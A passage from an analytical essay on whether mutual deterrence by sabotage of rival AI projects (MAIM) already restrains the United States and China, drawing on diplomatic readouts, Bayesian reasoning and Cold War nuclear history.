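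Lonergan quotes both governments' readouts of the leaders' meeting. According to the American readout, the leaders agreed to establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to the Chinese readout, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, and must keep it under human control. The Chinese wording is less definite, and the sentences Lonergan quotes do not mention the incident channel.

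Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

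Neither government mentions attacks on AI projects in these statements. They do not threaten such attacks, promise to refrain from them or name a kind of AI research that would justify them. Mazarr has proposed that both countries formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. If American leaders were worried about Chinese sabotage, we would expect them to ask for such a commitment early. They may have raised the matter in private, but the published results deal with other dangers.

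Lonergan classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreements include no means of verification or enforcement, and she does not expect them to restrain AI development in either country. An incident channel could still become useful for MAIM, because a government whose laboratory had suffered an unexplained failure could ask its rival about it before retaliating.

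Chinese officials might not answer an American call. AsiaOne cites the China scholar Carla Freeman, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer.

Experts outside government have gone further than the diplomats. In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out proposals from two participants in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear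 weapons or attack nuclear command systems, protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

Even these proposals would not rule out a maiming attack. Sisson's rule would allow a cyberattack on an AI laboratory as long as a person had decided to launch it. Jiang's list of protected infrastructure, as AsiaOne reports it, does not name AI data centres. Both experts are trying to prevent a machine from starting a war by accident, whereas MAIM concerns attacks that leaders order deliberately.

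Governments that feared each other's AI projects might agree to warn each other of large training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through an example in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but neither has to stop. He thinks such a bargain is plausible when neither side expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. A leading country that did expect a monopoly would lose part of its advantage by giving warning, so it would have no incentive to join.

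Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might produce a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the threat of sabotage creates that mutual vulnerability. If so, American leaders should already doubt that they could turn a lead into a monopoly, and should find a bargain over warning attractive. The published results of the talks contain nothing so specific. But the difficulty of verification alone could explain that. In 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, Moscow offered three, and they settled on a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

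Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue without relying on threats of sabotage that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. They may be right about what the two governments should do, but they still saw a need to argue for restraint in November 2026, which suggests that the governments were not already exercising it.

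### Why is there no known sabotage?

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody could see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Twenty months later, neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have disabled one of the other's leading AI projects. Deterrence might be working, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | What else we should expect to see | The record up to December 2026 |
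|---|---|---|
| Deterrence works | Leaders give up or reshape projects for fear of attack | No known example |
| No project has come close enough to the line | Rivals are not alarmed yet, but become so as AI takes over more research | Fits most accounts of official thinking in both countries |
| Sabotage is happening unseen | Unexplained failures at leading laboratories | Impossible to rule out, but progress has stayed fast |
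| The threat is empty | A project openly crosses the line and nobody attacks | No clear test yet |

The absence of known sabotage barely helps us choose between the four explanations, because it is likely under all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that we start by thinking them equally likely, and that the chance of the public seeing no sabotage is 80% if it is happening secretly and 95% otherwise. Seeing none then raises the probability that deterrence works from 25% to 26%.

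Evidence about restraint is much more informative. Suppose the chance that nobody would publicly link any decision to a fear of sabotage is 20% if deterrence is working and 90% if it is not. That silence would then lower the probability that deterrence is working to about 7%. Someone who thinks governments usually hide such decisions might raise the 20% to 60%, which would make the probability 19%. Anyone who claims that deterrence already works therefore has to explain why nobody has publicly linked a decision to a fear of sabotage.

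The record best fits the idea that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to test deterrence. Chinese experts apparently do not see a decisive American lead approaching, and at Google DeepMind in October people were still steering or contributing to most code changes. If no government thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, none has had to decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could still be right about what would happen in a crisis, but the calm so far would not be evidence that they are.

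Unseen sabotage deserves serious attention because China has secretly carried out large cyber operations against the United States. In May 2023, the US government formally warned about Volt Typhoon, an extensive campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese state had penetrated American networks (Statecraft & Strategy, *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace*, 2026). *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, says that China has built its hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. Such access could help deter an American bid for superintelligence, but only if American leaders expected China to use it against such a bid.

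Ferren and his co-authors also think that the United States lacks both the defences and the credible deterrent to counter Chinese hacking. If they are right, fear of retaliation is not a strong reason for China to leave the laboratories alone. China has either hidden its sabotage well or not wanted to commit any. It seems more likely that China has not wanted a large campaign than that it has hidden one. The known cases of Chinese activity against American AI companies involve copying their work, which gives China an interest in keeping those companies productive.

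Neither government has publicly threatened sabotage, so it is slightly misleading to call the threat empty. But China may lack the means to stop a project that is spread across several companies, or its leaders may prefer second place to the risk of war. These explanations can overlap, and they may differ between the two countries. The United States could pose a real threat to some future Chinese project even if China poses none to American projects.

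The best evidence for deterrence would be records showing that leaders had given up something they wanted. For example, the White House might have stopped a laboratory from automating its research because it expected a Chinese attack. Heavy spending on buried data centres would be weaker evidence, since it would indicate that leaders believed in the threat but not that they were holding back. Investigators could expose hidden sabotage by tracing a failure to an intruder. A run of failures in only the leading company's most important projects would also be suspicious, because ordinary faults should affect its competitors too.

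The threat of sabotage may be empty, or no project may have come close enough to provoke it. We probably can't tell which until a laboratory openly hands its research over to AI. If China then issued warnings or interfered, the lack of such a project would explain the earlier calm. If it protested and did nothing more, the threat would look empty. Abecassis suggests working out in advance when we would expect the United States or China to turn to deterrence. Without such a prediction, a defender of MAIM could explain every quiet year by saying that no project had come close enough yet.

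## Can deterrence that needs upkeep be called a default?

MAIM's defenders are unclear about whether anyone has to build deterrence, which makes it harder to predict when it should appear. In a section headed "MAIM Is the Default Regime", Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states need only recognise their shared vulnerability, without lengthy treaty negotiations. But in the next section, "How to Maintain a MAIM Regime", they recommend clearer escalation ladders, formal understandings not to fortify data centres, and inspections. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt AI projects together.

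Deterrence that needs maintenance can be a default, since a deterrent can work today even if it would decay without upkeep. The need for maintenance becomes an objection to calling it a default if any of the listed measures must be in place before anyone is deterred.

### Maintenance and preconditions

A measure merely stabilizes a deterrent that already works if a government considering a bid for dominance would expect sabotage to ruin its project even without that measure.

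| Measure | Purpose | Could deterrence work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres far from cities | Fewer deaths in an attack | Yes |
| Controls on chip smuggling | Keep AI chips from reckless regimes and extremists | Yes, between the great powers |
| A clear escalation ladder | Keep a limited attack from looking like the start of a war | Yes, but with more risk of war |
| Limits on fortification | Keep large projects exposed | Yes, until owners protect their projects |
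| Joint off-switches | Let states stop projects together | Yes, if each state can stop them alone |
| Inspections | Tell dangerous projects from ordinary services | Only if spies can tell them apart |
| Common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage | Make leaders expect an attack | Not unless they expect one anyway |

The last two rows are the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge for deterrence to hold. Deterrence requires slightly less than that, because American leaders who privately expected a Chinese attack might hold back even if Beijing didn't know they expected it. But someone has to expect an attack. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that MAIM can work only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and there is little sign that they do.

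Whether deterrence requires inspections is less clear. A threat against building an enormous new data centre could work without them, since rivals would probably see the construction. But a threat against an intelligence recursion, the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, comes close to requiring inspections or a very well-placed spy.

Part of the objection that *Superintelligence Strategy* raises against a voluntary moratorium on AI development also applies to MAIM. The paper calls such a treaty toothless, partly because states could not verify it and would suspect each other of cheating. MAIM adds the threat of force, which makes cheating more dangerous but no easier to detect. A government that cannot detect a secret project under a treaty cannot detect one under MAIM either.

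Hendrycks and Khoja try to resolve the tension by distinguishing minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms that include verification and enforcement. The distinction is sensible, but in the same essay they write that if states are rational and do not adopt cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". If so, the default is conflict over AI projects, and deterrence is something states might achieve through upkeep. Similarly, the basic equilibrium in Root's game-theoretic model is mutual sabotage.

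### How nuclear vulnerability became deterrence

The nuclear case is a fair test because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it. They say that mutual deterrence seemed a natural by-product of building nuclear weapons but still needed deliberate maintenance, which culminated in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

The Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949 ended the American monopoly but did not create MAD. For years afterward, the Soviets had few weapons that could reach the United States, and an American first strike might have destroyed most of them.

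*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 essay by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, calls the nuclear balance "in fact precarious" and disputes the assumption, held by many people in the West, that thermonuclear weapons had made aggression irrational. To deter an attack, a country needed weapons that could survive a surprise strike, receive their orders and get through the enemy's defences, and each of those abilities cost money and took years of engineering.

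Both superpowers paid to put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its arsenal. In *Variable MADness* (Strategic Simplicity, 2025), the nuclear strategist Austin Long judges that the Soviet build-up had met the conditions for mutual assured destruction (MAD) by the mid to late 1960s. That was more than fifteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

Acceptance came later still, as Lawrence Freedman describes in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of essays on a book by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, opposed missile defences because he thought they would fail and would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles. He could not stop their development, but engineers soon put several warheads on each missile, and nobody could explain how defences would cope.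 Soviet leaders at first dismissed McNamara's reasoning but later accepted it. In the ABM Treaty, each side agreed to keep its missile defences very small.

Even then, many Americans saw mutual vulnerability as something to escape. Donald Brennan, a strategist who favoured missile defence, had added "mutual" to McNamara's "assured destruction" in 1969 to get the acronym MAD, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. He accepted that mutual vulnerability might be inevitable for a time but did not want the United States to perpetuate it.

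This history supports Hendrycks and colleagues on treaties. The superpowers had survived crises over Berlin and Cuba before they agreed to limit missile defences, so some form of deterrence already existed and the treaty made it more stable. The history gives less support to the idea that vulnerability produces deterrence by default. Before the treaty, both governments spent heavily on forces designed to make retaliation certain, and the threat of retaliation dominated their leaders' thinking in crises. Neither the United States nor China is known to have made a comparable effort to ensure it could stop the other's AI.

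### A fact about arsenals

Jervis gave the best reason to think that a deterrent can exist whatever governments say about it. He wrote in 1989 that MAD is "a fact, not a policy". Charles Glaser explains in Gavin's collection that Jervis meant each superpower could destroy the other's society in retaliation, and could do about as much damage by striking second as by striking first. Their cities would have remained vulnerable even if officials had rejected the idea.

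American officials often did reject it, or at least planned as if they did. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* describes how the United States spent the later Cold War acquiring weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos and planning for a long nuclear war. Except perhaps for the ABM Treaty, the arms talks of the 1970s produced little beyond very high ceilings on weapons. Jervis's *The Madness beyond MAD* (1984) criticised the Carter and Reagan administrations for preparing to block Soviet forces at every level of violence. He thought they were applying ideas to nuclear weapons that made sense only before such weapons existed.

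A defender of MAIM could apply this argument to 2026 and say that if plans for winning a nuclear war did not refute MAD, speeches about winning the AI race do not refute MAIM. This reply weakens some of the evidence that American and Chinese leaders are not deterred, because what leaders say, and even what they build, can be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis. But nuclear deterrence was tested in crises. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to Gavin's collection, notes that leaders facing the prospect of nuclear war repeatedly pulled back. No government is known to have pulled back from an AI project in this way.

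The leaders who stepped back also knew from Hiroshima what they were risking. As Tannenwald points out, Jervis himself made beliefs central to his theory. The exposure of large data centres may well be a fact in Jervis's sense. It would remain one even if no politician had heard of MAIM, but in that case it would not restrain anyone.

Mutual nuclear vulnerability also had a large margin for error. Glaser estimates that a country would have to hit somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down its enemy's society, and each superpower had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 200 arriving warheads were enough, an attacker would have had to destroy or intercept more than 98% of the other side's force to escape that outcome. The other side could also make this harder fairly cheaply by building more missiles or hiding them better.

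A nuclear deterrent could work even if nearly all of it failed, but sabotage has to succeed against most of its target. In the earlier example of a company with ten sites and a project that needs only five, a rival would have to disable six sites to slow the project, and then keep them disabled.

Even the nuclear margin did not reassure everyone. In Gavin's collection, Long argues that MAD was a variable. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic weapons, yet its leaders feared an American surprise attack. One adviser to the Soviet defence ministry calculated that the country's land-based missiles could hit only 80 of the 200 targets required in retaliation. Long attributes the fear largely to economic and technological weakness, which left Soviet leaders doubting that they could keep up.

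A reader disputed his conclusion in a comment on *Variable MADness*, arguing that the Soviet Union could easily have maintained MAD and struggled only because it wanted to match the United States. Nuclear explosions on 80 American targets would have been a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, so the calculation is better evidence of Soviet anxiety than of an American president's ability to attack safely. The anxiety is what matters for MAIM, because if leaders with thousands of warheads could doubt their deterrent, leaders who depend on reaching a rival's data centres in time have more reason to doubt theirs.

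### The ABM Treaty as a model

Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying AI projects, which would do for AI what the ABM Treaty did for nuclear weapons. The parallel holds in one important respect. A defence that seems harmless to its owner can alarm a rival, and even rumours of one may be enough, so an agreement to forgo such defences can calm both sides.

A ban on fortified data centres would preserve each side's ability to attack first, whereas the ABM Treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr therefore objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which in his view kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike.

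The ban would also be harder to define. Missile defences needed large radars and launch sites, which satellites could see. A rule against underground data centres might work similarly, but an AI company's most important protection may be its cybersecurity, which satellites can't see and which also keeps out criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep model weights away from terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, explains that security would then have to be strong enough to stop thieves who do not work for a state, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Companies seem unlikely to aim for that level of security, or governments to ask for it.

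MAD also needed upkeep, so needing upkeep does not rule MAIM out as a default. Today's largest AI projects became vulnerable by default, and the temptation to sabotage them might arise that way too. Restraint would still depend on leaders recognising the danger and on threats that could stop a project, and vulnerability does not guarantee either.

### Preserve the vulnerability or reduce it?

Hendrycks and Khoja would preserve the standoff. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt to AI development unless each could detect and stop cheating, and they don't expect states to adopt verification quickly without a strong reason. The danger of sabotage would give a state that wants to keep developing AI a reason to let others inspect its projects. The standoff is supposed to last for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that is easier to verify.

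This plan depends on the threat of sabotage. It assumes that states are already able and inclined to damage each other's AI projects, and that diplomacy can turn this into a safer arrangement. If the threat is too weak to frighten states, it won't push them towards inspections either.

Mazarr regards the same vulnerability as a temptation to attack. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

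- The United States and China would promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, and on misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry, and society in general, much harder to disable.

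The last part matters most to him. He wants the AI equivalent of a secure second strike, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. He concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The advice in Resilient Equilibrium makes sense if neither government currently thinks in MAIM's terms and superintelligence arrives gradually. There would then be no sabotage deterrent to lose, so protecting data centres would have little downside. If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, his advice could be harmful, because China would find it harder to stop a well-protected American project that began a dangerous recursion, and Chinese leaders would know this.

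Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, as part of a strategy they call AGI Rideout. They would combine this resilience with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, which might otherwise encourage aggression. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI unfolds and to keep options open for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They see the danger in the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that could withstand a rival's early lead would have less reason to panic about one.

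Both sides cite the Cold War as a precedent, and both have a point. MAD depended on cities being vulnerable and weapons being protected. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres rather like the cities, whose vulnerability discouraged both superpowers from aggression, while Mazarr treats them more like the missiles, which invited attack if they were easy to destroy. An AI project could resemble both, because the same chips may run a country's economy and develop its next weapons. The nuclear analogy cannot settle which resemblance matters more, though an attacker could gain a great deal by destroying data centres first, as with missiles.

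Abecassis of MIRI accepts the idea of deterrence but thinks it needs an earlier trigger. In his framework, a red line must be impossible to bypass on the way to the forbidden act, and rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM's red line fails these conditions, so he prefers limits on chip production or concentrated computing power. States would then deter the development of advanced AI altogether, instead of waiting for a project to become threatening.

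An earlier red line would make deterrence even less of a default. The leading companies already have huge concentrations of computing power and are building more. A limit low enough to prevent advanced AI would probably require them to give some of it up, and states have not begun to threaten each other over such a limit. Abecassis's proposal implies that states may already have motives for deterrence but lack a workable deterrent.

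### The Threat of Sabotage regime

Barnett and Scher come closest to accepting the word "default", though they doubt that it describes the present. One of the possible futures they set out is Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening each other's projects. They write that this "may be a default", because states might slow their rivals without any international cooperation if sabotage were easy enough. But they place the world of 2025 largely in another scenario, Light-Touch, in which private companies develop AI with little government interference.

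The stability of deterrence would depend on how well states could see and sabotage each other's projects, and on what Barnett and Scher call breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project within that time. Even a timely attack could fail if it disabled too little of the project's computing power, as in the earlier example of a six-month recursion.

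States could improve the odds by agreeing to more monitoring, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare such dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the major naval powers scrapped existing warships. They also say that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical to making the regime possible. If so, some of the diplomacy that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as maintenance would have to happen before the regime could exist.

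They would not want the regime to last in any case. They think it carries a high risk of war, and that two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. They would rather use the monitoring built under Threat of Sabotage to create an Off Switch, their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development everywhere.

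Without upkeep, the regime could also become more dangerous over time. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other, since victims learn from each attack which gap to close. *Against racing to AGI* says that AI companies may be able to use so many AI systems to fix software flaws that even a determined government could not hack in. Covert sabotage could also become harder as physical security and surveillance improved. Deterrence would then rest on missile strikes alone, which would make it dangerously unstable. Even one major power that had lost its quieter options and still feared for its survival might see missiles as the only way to stop its rival.
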